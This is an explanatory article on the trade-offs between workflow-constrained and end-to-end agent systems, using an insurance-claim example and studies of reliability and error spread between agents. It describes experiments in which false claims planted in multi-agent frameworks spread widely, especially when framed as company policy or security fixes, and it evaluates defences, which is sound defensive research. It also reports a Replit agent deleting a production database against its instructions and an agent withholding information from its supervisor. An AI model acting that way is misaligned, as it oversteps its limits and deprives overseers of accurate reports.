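# Reliability-First Multi-Agent Systems and End-to-End Agentic Systems: The Architectural Trade-offs

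## What are the two ways of building an agent system?

An AI agent system is software in which one or more language models carry out a task by acting on other software, such as by searching a database, editing a file, sending a message or ordering a payment. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and on its own can only produce text. To let it act, engineers give it tools, which are functions the model calls by writing a name and arguments, for instance a policy search with a policy number. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result as text, which the model takes in before its next output. An agent is a language model run in a loop of reading the situation, choosing an action and seeing the result. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, permissions and checks.

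Builders of an agent system must decide how much of its behaviour to fix before a run begins. They can write a workflow, a sequence or graph of steps that calls a model at particular points, or they can let the model direct its own process. This is the main distinction in *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic describes workflows as running models and tools along "predefined code paths", and uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs the process. Much other writing also uses "agent" for a model confined to one step of a workflow.

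A constrained system is a strict form of the workflow approach. Code outside the agents fixes the steps, limits what the agents may send each other, and checks what they produce, often against stored rules and facts. At the other extreme, an end-to-end system gives a model a goal and tools and lets it decide the steps, including whether to start more agents. The model has usually been trained on whole tasks.

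### Two definitions

Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of how agents have changed, put the contrast into two formulas. Their name for the older kind of design is "pipeline-based", and its formula is

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

Here, a is the action the system finally takes. π is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. So π_θ is the behaviour of the model by itself. The function f_pipeline is the logic that people write around the model.

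Suppose a model handling an insurance claim on its own would approve it with probability 0.7, ask for a photograph with probability 0.2, and pay immediately with probability 0.1. A pipeline that allows payment only after a policy lookup rules out immediate payment. The pipeline could also run the lookup regardless of what the model proposed.

The formula for the newer, "model-native" design is

π_agent ≡ π_θ

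The sign ≡ means that the agent's policy is identical to the model's policy. Given a state s (the task, the earlier tool calls and their results), the model directly chooses an action a with probability π_θ(a|s), and training adjusts θ to raise a score for completing the task. In a pipeline, an engineer can rewrite f and leave θ alone. If the identity held exactly, there would be no f to rewrite, and changing how the agent responds to a given state would mean changing the model.

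Most deployed agents lie somewhere between the formulas, because even a harness that refuses payments above a limit is a small f. The first definition also counts a prompt as part of the pipeline, so a model with a written procedure in its instructions belongs on the pipeline side, even if no code ever chooses its next step. This groups together two different kinds of control. An instruction changes the probabilities in π_θ, whereas a restriction in code removes an action. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) relies on this difference when it proposes putting ordinary programs in charge of agents, so that code enforces each rule instead of relying on the model to follow it. The difference matters in practice because a model can violate its instructions, as when an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

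### How many agents, and who decides?

Agent systems differ in how many agents they have and in whether handwritten logic or the model chooses the next step. All four combinations exist, although people often use "multi-agent" as if it meant "constrained" and "single agent" as if it meant "autonomous". *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) sorts systems that fix software bugs only by what chooses the next step, calling the approach procedural if handwritten logic chooses it and agentic if the model does.

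Sang and colleagues describe Perplexity's early AI search as a fixed pipeline that expanded the user's query, retrieved pages and generated an answer. A model that never chooses its next step is barely an agent under the definition above, but researchers still count it as one. OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI is also built around one model, but according to *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), it runs a simple loop in which the model chooses the next tool at every turn.

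The same split appears in systems with many agents. *CodeMeepo* (2026) describes a system that ports software repositories using specialised coding agents, which hand work to one another by writing files. A state machine, a program with fixed stages and permitted moves between them, determines which agent runs next and when a phase ends, so an agent cannot stop the run by announcing that the migration is complete. In the Kimi K2.5 swarm from the Chinese company Moonshot, a model makes these decisions. It acts as the orchestrator, handing out subtasks and combining the results, and one of its possible actions is to create a new agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of such orchestrators,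 the key difference from a predefined multi-agent workflow is that the set of agents is not fixed before the run.

| | One agent | Many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outside code decides the next step | Perplexity's early AI search | CodeMeepo |
| A model decides the next step | Codex CLI | Kimi K2.5 swarm |

The rows can overlap because different levels of one system can be controlled in different ways. Once started, each CodeMeepo agent runs its own loop of reading files, executing commands and editing code. The state machine also relies on the agents' reports, and the paper concedes that processing a mistaken report by fixed rules does not make it correct.

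The line between the rows also blurs when a model plans the steps before most of the work starts. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* presents a feature of its coding agent in which the model writes an orchestration script for the task, and the script then runs tens to hundreds of agents. Ordinary software executes the script, and according to Anthropic's documentation, a user can read it and run it again. Once written, the plan behaves much like a workflow that a person wrote.

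### One insurance claim, two designs

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Nemo, a system the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025. In the case it presents, a storm cuts the power to a house in Adelaide for 20 hours, AUD 250 worth of food spoils, and the owner files a claim. Whatever the design, a system handling this claim has to take it in, look up the policy, decide and pay.

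In a constrained system, a designer decides the steps for handling a claim before it arrives. At intake, a model turns the owner's free text into a form with fixed fields for the policy number, date, cause of loss and amount. A program checks the form against a schema, a machine-checkable description of the fields and their types, and rejects the form if something is missing. Code can then use the policy number to look up the policy in the database, without a model.

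For the decision, the builder may have a model answer a narrow question, such as whether a given clause covers a given cause, or may leave the model out. *ATA* (2025) leaves the model out. It translates the policy's terms into formal logic once, optionally with corrections by human experts, and translates each new claim into facts in the same logic. A theorem prover then works out whether the terms cover the facts, and an auditor can trace the proof back to the terms. However, a mistake in translating the claim would still give a valid proof about the wrong facts. Payment follows a fixed rule, perhaps with a person's approval.

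Nemo divides this work among seven agents. A planner starts the process and a cyber agent monitors data security. Three others check the coverage, the weather and signs of fraud, and another sets the payout. An audit agent then summarises everything for an employee, who decides on the payment. Allianz says a claim reaches this human review less than five minutes after filing. It does not say whether the planner chooses the order of the checks or just starts a fixed sequence, so knowing the number of agents is not enough to tell which row of the table Nemo belongs in.

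In the end-to-end version, the model starts with a goal (settle this claim under the policy terms), the terms, and tools for searching policies, checking weather records, writing to the customer and issuing a payment. It chooses which steps to take and in what order. It may check the weather before the policy, ask for a photograph of the fridge, start a second agent to look for fraud, or decide that AUD 250 is too little to justify a fraud check. People still decide which tools are available and what limits the harness puts on them, such as requiring an employee to approve any payment above AUD 500.

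Suppose the power failed instead because a builder next door cut through the cable, and the intake form offers only storm, fire, theft and appliance breakdown. If the designers of the constrained system provided an exit for unmatched cases, the claim goes to a person and the customer waits. Otherwise, the model has to pick the nearest label, and every later step relies on that label.

*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) considers the same problem for personal assistants that run on pre-built workflows. When no workflow matches a request, the strictest version of the design refuses it or makes the user wait while a team of AI agents builds and tests a new workflow. The most permissive version lets a model improvise immediately and builds the workflow for next time. The user doesn't have to wait, but that one request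 is handled without the robustness that workflows are meant to provide.

An end-to-end system does not need a claim to fit a predefined category. The model can read the exclusions, check who cut the cable and perhaps suggest that the builder's insurer should pay. It can also misread a clause and pay out under a rule that does not exist. Nobody will have tested the sequence of steps that led to that error, because the model chose them while handling the claim.

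*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compares two arrangements on a much larger claims procedure, a flowchart with 55 steps and six decision points. A companion paper, *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026), counts 2,381 paths through it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 200 simulated claims under each arrangement. In the first, the workflow framework LangGraph gave the model instructions for only the current step and made an extra model call at each decision point to choose the branch. In the second, the model had the whole flowchart in its prompt and kept track of its own position.

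A second model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on whether it followed the procedure through to an end point, and scores of 3 or less counted as failures. The LangGraph version failed on 17% of claims and the other version on 5%. Wrong steps in the procedure caused many of the failures. A claim misclassified at intake led to the wrong questions, then to a wrong finding on coverage, and finally to no resolution. In one conversation about a collision with a deer, the LangGraph version asked again for details that the customer had already given and never reached a settlement.

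The scoring model was also a version of Claude, so its scores might have been biased toward Claude's freer prose. Dennis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score everything again. The advantage in how natural the conversations sounded nearly vanished, but the advantages in task success, accuracy and consistency remained. A more serious limit is that the customers were simulated and the procedures were purely conversational. For the Adelaide claim, the experiment covers the conversation but not actually looking up a policy or moving money. The winning version also was not fully end-to-end, because people had written the procedure and the model only navigated it.

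The companion paper describes a small model trained on conversations generated from the same flowchart, which put the procedure in the model's parameters instead of in code or a prompt. This model reached 92–98% of the quality of the version with the flowchart in its prompt. Its designers had fixed the procedure in advance, but no outside code made the model follow it.

### Four meanings of reliability

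A claims manager who asks for a reliable system could want any of four things. The system should pay the right claims the right amounts. It should treat the same claim the same way every time. It should follow the rules, such as checking identity before paying, even when skipping the check would do no harm. And when something goes wrong, it should stop, limit the damage and alert a person.

A system can easily have one of these properties without another. For example, a system that rejects every claim is perfectly repeatable but mostly wrong, and one that pays the correct amount without checking identity gets the right result but breaks a rule.

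In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) built measures that keep such properties separate from accuracy. To measure repeatability, they run each task several times, take the share of successes p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The measure deliberately ignores correctness, so five successes in five runs and five failures in five runs both score 1. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04.

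Rabanser and colleagues record how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe each violation is, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent that does something severely harmful in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99, so they don't average safety into their overall figure.

Measuring how a system handles failure takes more than one test. Rabanser and colleagues test whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and whether it copes when tools return errors. They also test reworded instructions and changed data formats, since a system that works only on familiar phrasing is not dependable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that systems that act on the outside world or keep memories need tests of recoverability and governability.

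The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task on two benchmarks, one for general assistant work and one for simulated customer service. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. Some aspects of reliability improved more than others. Newer models broke far fewer rules and estimated their own chances of success more accurately, but their repeatability hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since had successors. Still, the results are a reason to distrust any claim that a design or a model is "more reliable" unless the kind of reliability is specified.

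### Is reliability a property of the architecture?

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, makes the strongest general claim for the constrained approach: "reliability is, first and foremost, an architectural property". He attributes reliability to dividing a system into parts with narrow duties, restricting what passes between them, and surrounding the parts that reason with monitors and checks. Without these measures, he argues, even the best models will behave inconsistently and be hard to audit.

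His running example is an agent that looks after the electrical systems of a vehicle fleet. A vehicle overheats, and a model suggests that recent fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells. Before the system acts, a verifier (any check that accepts or rejects an output) compares the suggestion with known faults and rules, and a simulation estimates the risk. If the risk is high, the system may reduce the vehicle's power, which it can reverse. If any check fails, it does nothing to the vehicle, writes a short explanation and calls a person. These safeguards leave a wrong suggestion few ways to cause harm.

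This is an illustration, not an experiment, and part of the claim is true by definition. Nowaczyk counts a system as reliable only if its failures are known, contained and recoverable, it can be audited, and people can override it. A bare model could not meet that standard, however accurate it became. Evidence can settle whether structure outside the model also makes results more correct and more repeatable.

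Geambasu and colleagues hypothesize that it will, citing forty years of software engineering in which robustness came from process rather than from any one excellent component. Sang and colleagues expect the surrounding software to stop compensating for models' limitations and instead provide services such as identity management and monitoring. If they are right, scaffolding built to help a weak model succeed could become useless to a strong one or get in its way.

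The claims experiment supports half of Nowaczyk's position. Changing the architecture while keeping the same model more than tripled the failure rate, so architecture matters. But the version with more outside structure failed more often. That structure supplied instructions piece by piece and routed the conversation, and a model made the routing decisions. The experiment did not test the permissions, verifiers and safe stops that Nowaczyk emphasizes most, and it measured the quality of conversations, not broken rules or contained failures. The study by Rabanser and colleagues cannot show whether those controls work either, because it varied the models and used a single harness for each benchmark.

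A proper test would keep the model and the tasks the same, add or remove one constraint at a time, and report the four senses separately, since there is no reason to expect the same result for each. If the code is sound, a hard limit of AUD 500 on payments holds whichever model the system uses. But correctly deciding whether the owner in Adelaide was owed her AUD 250 may depend more on how well the model reads than on anything built around it.

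## Why do errors spread when agents pass messages?

A system that usually gets each step of a task right can still get most tasks wrong. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the result. The task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps at 95% each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

This supports both adding checks between steps and having fewer steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) also calculate how many steps a system can take before its chance of success falls to a chosen level s. The answer is about ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy of each step. The chance of success drops to 50% after about 14 steps if p is 95%, 69 if p is 99%, and 693 if p is 99.9%. A gain in accuracy that hardly shows on a short test can therefore multiply the length of task a system can finish.

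The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that errors are never corrected. All three assumptions are false for real agents. Some make the formula's result too high, and others make it too low.

Accuracy tends to fall as a run gets longer, so the true figure is lower than 36%. Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary pairing common words with numbers, and on each turn the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Most models did the first turn almost perfectly, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Even when the history contained no mistakes, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused part of the decline. Planting wrong totals in the history lowered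 accuracy further, except in models that reason at length before answering.

Clustered errors raise the completion rate. Suppose every step always succeeds on half of all claims and succeeds 90% of the time on the other half. The average success rate per step is still 95%, but the system now completes 56% of claims overall and only 12% of the hard half. Clustering also makes agents less useful as checks on each other. If two agents run on the same model and fail on the same claims, the second will catch fewer of the first's errors than its own accuracy suggests.

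Recovery also helps. If an agent repairs half its wrong steps before anything depends on them, its effective accuracy is 97.5% per step, which gives it a 60% chance of completing 20 steps without an unrepaired error. Repair is harder once a mistake has changed a file or database as well as the agent's own notes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by saving matching checkpoints of both. The agent can return to a point before the mistake while keeping what it learned from the failed attempt, and this raised success rates across several models and harnesses.

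*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding a "useful null model", meaning a baseline to compare results with. One of its examples is Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a loop and rarely recovers. A steady 5% risk of error per step would not produce that pattern.

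### How a guess becomes a fact

All of this can happen to a single agent. Splitting the work between agents adds another source of error, because the receiving agent gets the sender's message but may never see the material it was based on.

In the Adelaide claim, a builder cut the cable, but the intake agent enters "storm" as the cause because a storm crossed the city that day. The form has no field for the owner's remark about the builder, so the coverage agent never sees it. Working from the recorded cause, the coverage agent correctly finds that the policy covers storms.

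*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which a supervisor told another agent to log in to a service with an email address. The second agent learned from the documentation that the service required a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor and went ahead with the wrong credentials. The supervisor never asked why the login failed.

A single agent can lose information in much the same way when its harness compresses a long context into a summary. In *Governance Decay*, a study discussed by Chen and colleagues, compression erased safety constraints that the agent had received at the start. A summary written for the current task can easily omit a rule that hasn't come up yet. Using a single agent therefore reduces the number of handoffs but doesn't eliminate the loss of information.

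Messages can also lose the doubt attached to a claim. In one forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a sequential pipeline turned thin evidence into a confident probability because no later stage checked whether the evidence had any substance. Repetition makes this worse. If the fraud agent copies "storm" from the coverage agent's note, the agent that sets the payout has two reports that come from the same guess. Unless the messages record where each claim came from, the payout agent cannot tell a repeated claim from an independent finding.

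At that point, agents start agreeing with each other instead of checking. In another case from the same study, agents criticised each other's forecasts, and a correct minority view disappeared under pressure to agree. Adding a dedicated checker doesn't necessarily help. Cemri and colleagues describe a team of agents that wrote a chess program. The checking stage confirmed that the code compiled but not that the program followed the rules of chess.

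### Which failures are common, and which ones matter?

Cemri and colleagues built the first large catalogue of such failures, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Human experts developed the categories from 150 traces, and a language model then helped label a collection of 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The models were of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation. MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories:

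| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
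| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Many of these failures have little to do with messages, since an agent working alone can also repeat steps or fail to stop. Withheld information, ignored input and unasked questions together make up less than 10% of the total, though labellers may undercount omissions because they have to notice that something is missing.

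Counting failures also doesn't show which ones caused the bad result, because successful runs contain mistakes too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to failed and successful runs in a test of investigative agents. Incorrect verification best distinguished the two. For Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones.

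Labels for the causes of failure are somewhat inconsistent. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, failed runs often finish without any error signal, so someone has to infer the cause from the text. Language models that judged the same final answers disagreed about the more specific causes.

### What happened in 7,300 debates?

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) follow each agent's answer from round to round, which MAST does not do. They ran 7,300 debates on questions from fields including finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge and coding. The agents used open-weight models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-OSS-120B. In most of the non-coding debates, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence. It then saw the others' answers and reasons and could revise its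 own, for up to five rounds. If the agents still disagreed, a moderator chose the final answer.

Of the 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. Pitre and colleagues sorted the errors in these 3,211 traces into six categories, and one trace can fall into several. For comparison, they also labelled 500 successful multi-round debates from the six non-coding datasets. The last two columns cover only those datasets.

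| Category | What goes wrong | All failed traces | Failed, non-coding | Successful, non-coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The group doesn't repair an error, or loses the repair | 94.9% | 94% | 37% |
| Consensus | The group settles on an answer too early or for bad reasons | 83.4% | 93% | 51% |
| Coordination | Roles, turn-taking or the moderator cause or worsen an error | 53.0% | 53% | 14% |
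| Tools and evidence | Agents miss, misread or ignore evidence | 44.5% | 38% | 39% |
| Reasoning | An agent misunderstands the question or reasons badly | 43.3% | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | Agents don't share or challenge reasoning effectively | 14.2% | 18% | 35% |

At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates. Reasoning and evidence errors were about equally common in successful and failed debates, while the large differences were in recovery, consensus and coordination. The widest gap was in how often groups kept a wrong interpretation of the question after someone had offered a correction or an alternative, which happened in 60% of failures and 8% of successes. Pitre and colleagues conclude that whether agents recover from mistakes matters more than whether they make them.

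That conclusion is plausible, but the table makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. A recovery failure means roughly that the group did not end up with the better answer, so applying that label to a failed run comes close to restating that it failed. The labelling model was also told that something had gone wrong in the failed runs and asked what, whereas it was not told the outcome of the successful runs. In a separate part of the study, one annotator labelled 304 debates, half of them correct, without knowing the outcomes. Premature consensus was almost equally common in the correct and incorrect debates, whereas in the main comparison it was 3.5 times as common in failures.

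The record of how answers changed doesn't depend on those labels. The initial majority was wrong in 61% of debates, and about a third of these groups went on to reach the correct answer. It was right in the other 39%, and about a tenth of these groups switched to a wrong answer. So discussion helped more often than it hurt, except on ethics questions, where 12% of debates went from a correct majority to a wrong answer and only 3% went from a wrong majority to the correct answer.

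Correct minorities prevailed less often in larger groups. With three agents, a correct minority prevailed in 7.9% of debates and was overruled in 11.4%, compared with 2.5% and 17.7% with seven agents. Stated confidence was a poor guide to who was right. It rose by about 10 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by about 6 in those that ended with a correct one, and even the groups that were wrong finished at nearly 90% confidence.

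The best evidence on design comes from pairs of configurations that differed in one factor and faced the same questions. Retrieval, which gave agents supporting documents, cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. This is not very surprising, since agents without documents had to answer from memory and discussion could not supply a fact that none of them had. Going from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures. Adding a hierarchy did not either, although it made groups switch back and forth less often. Explicit roles had no detectable effect.

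### A model of error cascades

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim like an infection. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, meaning that its output states the claim or relies on it. The next round follows from

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − ∏_j (1 − β a_ij s_j(t))]

The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it. δ is the chance that it drops the claim in a given round, through forgetting, reconsidering or an outside check. The second term covers an agent that doesn't yet hold the claim. Here a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 otherwise, and β is the chance that a single message from an agent holding the claim passes the claim on. The product ∏ is the probability that every such message fails, so the expression in square brackets is the probability that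 at least one succeeds.

With β = 0.4, an agent picks up the claim with probability 0.4 from one infected neighbour, 0.64 from two and 0.78 from three. The model treats each message as a separate attempt, even if all three neighbours are repeating one source. This fits the payout agent, which cannot tell a repeated claim from an independent finding.

While few agents hold the claim, the equation is nearly linear, and the claim grows if

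βρ(A) > δ

The matrix A contains all the a_ij and records which agents read which others. Its spectral radius ρ(A), the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is roughly the factor by which the number of routes a message can take grows with each extra round. ρ(A) is 4 for five agents who all read each other and 2 for a hub exchanging messages with four workers, so with the same β and δ, the claim spreads more slowly at first through the hub.

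In a one-way chain, no message comes back, so ρ(A) is 0, the inequality never holds, and the criterion would never flag the chain as dangerous. Yet in a test with a five-agent chain, the planted text reached 92% of agents on average. The criterion detects whether a claim will keep circulating and growing, but a claim can spoil a chain's final output by passing down it just once. Many constrained systems are roughly one-way chains, so this is a serious gap for anyone using the formula to choose a design.

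The curves fit that test closely, but the planted text was a random codeword that agents had no reason to reject, so the test measured how faithfully agents copy text. The curves fit traces from more realistic attacks less closely.

### What happened to planted errors?

Xie and colleagues ran a more natural test in six common frameworks by adding a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to the first agent's instructions. By the end, every agent in five of the frameworks had adopted the notice, as had an average of 89% of agents in LangChain. Some of these teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent. However, the first agent received the notice as an instruction, which influences an agent much more strongly than a stray mistake of its own.

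In teams built around a hub, errors spread much further when they started in the hub than in a worker. An error planted in the hub reached all agents in both CrewAI and LangGraph. An error planted in a worker reached 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. The workers depended on the hub for their information, so a claim that the hub did not adopt could not reach the other workers.

Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder. When the correction came at step 2, 1.0 contaminated rounds had already built up, compared with 3.9 at step 6. That number would grow with time in almost any system, so it doesn't directly measure how strongly the agents resisted correction.

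In a separate experiment, the attacker could insert only one message into the conversation. A bare false claim almost never reached the final output in most settings, though its success rate was as high as 47% for MetaGPT on mathematics problems. The teams were much more vulnerable to claims that sounded like legitimate instructions. When the attacker presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, the success rate rose to between 77% and 100% in every framework except CrewAI, where it was 32% to 52%.

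### Stopping a claim between agents

The defence sits between agents and does not change the communication graph. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the defence holds the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. The record may neither support nor contradict most claims, and three modes handle these differently. The fast mode passes them on with a warning tag, the balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, and the strict mode verifies all of them.

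The results below are averaged over three frameworks and the three kinds of attack. A safe completion is a run whose output is usable and free of the planted claim.

| Defence | Output free of the claim | Safe completions | Tokens per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
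| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail (screens whole messages) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control-flow guard (checks who may act next) | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The last two rows show why blocking attacks isn't enough. Both competing methods often kept the false claim out of the output, but they usually stopped the agents from producing anything usable. Removing individual claims let the rest of the work continue.

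Detection also achieved little unless the software acted on it. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but switched off blocking and rollback, only 3% of outputs stayed clean, compared with 2% with no defence, and that version still used about 35,000 tokens. Without enforcement, the same agents that were passing on the claim decide whether to act on the warning.

The defence was less effective against some attacks than the averages suggest. In LangGraph, the fast mode kept only 58% of outputs clean when the attacker cited company policy, and all three modes kept 77% clean against the fake security fix. Verification relied on GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base the experimenters had built, so a deployment with less complete records would probably do worse. The attackers also did not adapt to the defence. In the cut-cable example, this kind of verification would help only if a trusted source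 had recorded what the builder did.

### From debate to delegation

Debates among mid-sized models differ from delegation among frontier models. Pitre and colleagues say their data do not properly cover software-development agents, heavy tool use or long tasks in which agents work through shared files. MAST's models are several generations old, and Xie and colleagues do not name the model their agents ran on, so the failure rates may be too high for current systems.

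The mix of failures should also change when an orchestrator briefs a sub-agent and receives a result, because there is usually no vote or series of rounds in which a correct minority can give in to the majority. Omissions matter more, because the sub-agent may have only the information in the brief and the orchestrator may receive only a summary of the work. A stronger model is more likely to detect missing information and look for it, but it needs some sign of the gap and access to the source.

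*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams whose agents act for different people or organisations and each keep their own context. Three of MAST's failure modes, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, require a shared process and so have no counterpart in these teams. MAST also omits some failures that arise only when agents have separate interests or private information.

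The hub experiments probably carry over best, because an orchestrator with sub-agents has the same structure. If so, an error in the orchestrator's brief is more dangerous than one in a sub-agent's report, because it can reach every sub-agent that receives the brief. An error in a report has to get past the orchestrator before it can spread.

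## How can messages between agents be constrained?

In the debates and the planted-claim experiments, errors passed between agents as ordinary text, and the software around the agents could not distinguish findings, guesses and instructions. A builder can restrict what a message may contain, who may send it and when. Researchers worked on such restrictions long before language models existed. The restrictions were limited then, and still are, because software can check a message's form much more easily than its meaning.

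### Early languages for agents

Around 1990, the research agency of the US Department of Defense launched the Knowledge Sharing Effort to let knowledge-based programs exchange knowledge. According to *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025), the project concluded that agents need one language for writing facts down, another for defining the terms in those facts, and a third for the conversation itself. The third was KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language). Its designers drew on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who had analysed speaking as a kind of action, so a KQML message names an act, such as telling or asking, separately from its content. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) began issuing standards in 1996, including a successor to KQML.

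FIPA defined these acts by the sender's state of mind, so an agent that informs another of a fact is supposed to believe it. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) pointed out that checking a message's syntax was trivial, but that nobody knew how to establish whether a program had such beliefs and intentions. He proposed a definition of knowledge that depends only on a program's internal states. By this definition, a program knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation in which the program could be in its present state. That makes checking realistic for a small program whose states people can list, but hardly for a language model.

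*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) also objects to definitions based on hidden mental states and prefers public commitments. A "quote", for example, may be the last price on an exchange or an offer to sell, and only the offer commits the seller to anything. FIPA also published a few interaction protocols, which specify the order in which messages may be sent. It drew them as diagrams without a formal meaning, so software could not verify that a protocol had the properties its designers wanted or that a message obeyed it.

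Language models removed much of the original need for a shared language, since they can usually interpret each other's plain-English messages. But ordinary code still cannot check such a message against a rule unless something interprets it first.

### Expressive or checkable?

*Distributed Agent System* (Yu, Chen and Li, 2026) describes the choice of a language for agents' messages as a trade-off between expressiveness and verifiability. Natural language is flexible but ambiguous, while a formal language is rigorous but cannot express everything that comes up in a changing industrial setting. The paper refers to the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the complexity of their grammars. Within that hierarchy, the trade-off is a mathematical fact. A program can always determine whether two finite-state descriptions allow exactly the same sequences of messages. Context-free grammars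 can describe nesting of unlimited depth, which finite-state descriptions cannot, but no program can determine for every pair of these grammars whether they allow the same sequences.

The analogy with English is looser, because problems with an English message usually come from its meaning rather than the complexity of its grammar. Yu and colleagues recommend a semi-formal protocol, in which code enforces the task limits, permitted steps and handoffs while the agents still reason in natural language. Their paper is a position paper without experiments, and it comes from the laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that built XFlow, a system of this kind.

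A designer can constrain some parts of a system more than others, for example by setting strict rules for the order of messages but allowing free text inside each message. The table below applies four increasingly strict constraints to the Adelaide claim, in which a builder cut the cable but the intake agent blamed a storm.

| Constraint | What it rules out | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
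| Free text | Nothing | The intake agent leaves out the cause, or describes it so vaguely that the coverage agent guesses |
| Schema | A missing cause, or an amount that isn't a number | The cause is "storm", or a payment order arrives before anyone has checked the coverage |
| Finite-state protocol | Payment before a coverage decision | The coverage decision is wrong, or two agents disagree about which step they have reached |
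| One global specification, from which software derives each agent's program | An agent waiting forever for a message that no other agent will send | All agents follow the plan, and the plan or the content is wrong |

### From a valid value to a shared one

If a schema is the only constraint, other agents can use a value as soon as it has the right shape. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that adds steps between an agent's output and the data that other agents rely on. Each workflow is a document that mixes prose for the agents with blocks of code. The code declares each shared value, which agents may read or propose it, and the conditions for moving to the next stage. Before the run, a compiler rejects the document if it refers to an undeclared value or a missing stage, or if it gives an agent permissions that conflict with the rules for a value.

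An agent can explain itself at any length during the run, and XFlow keeps the explanation for later inspection, but only a structured result can change a shared value. If a reviewer writes three approving paragraphs but never returns the field that means "passed", the review has not passed.

One of the examples is a workflow that writes, reviews and packages a research brief. Near the end, a packaging agent produces a delivery manifest, which goes through these steps:

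1. Before the agent runs, the manifest is unknown. The workflow has declared it, but it has no value.
2. The agent returns a manifest. XFlow stores it as proposed, records which turn produced it, and checks that this agent may propose it.
3. XFlow checks the manifest against its schema and marks it as validated.
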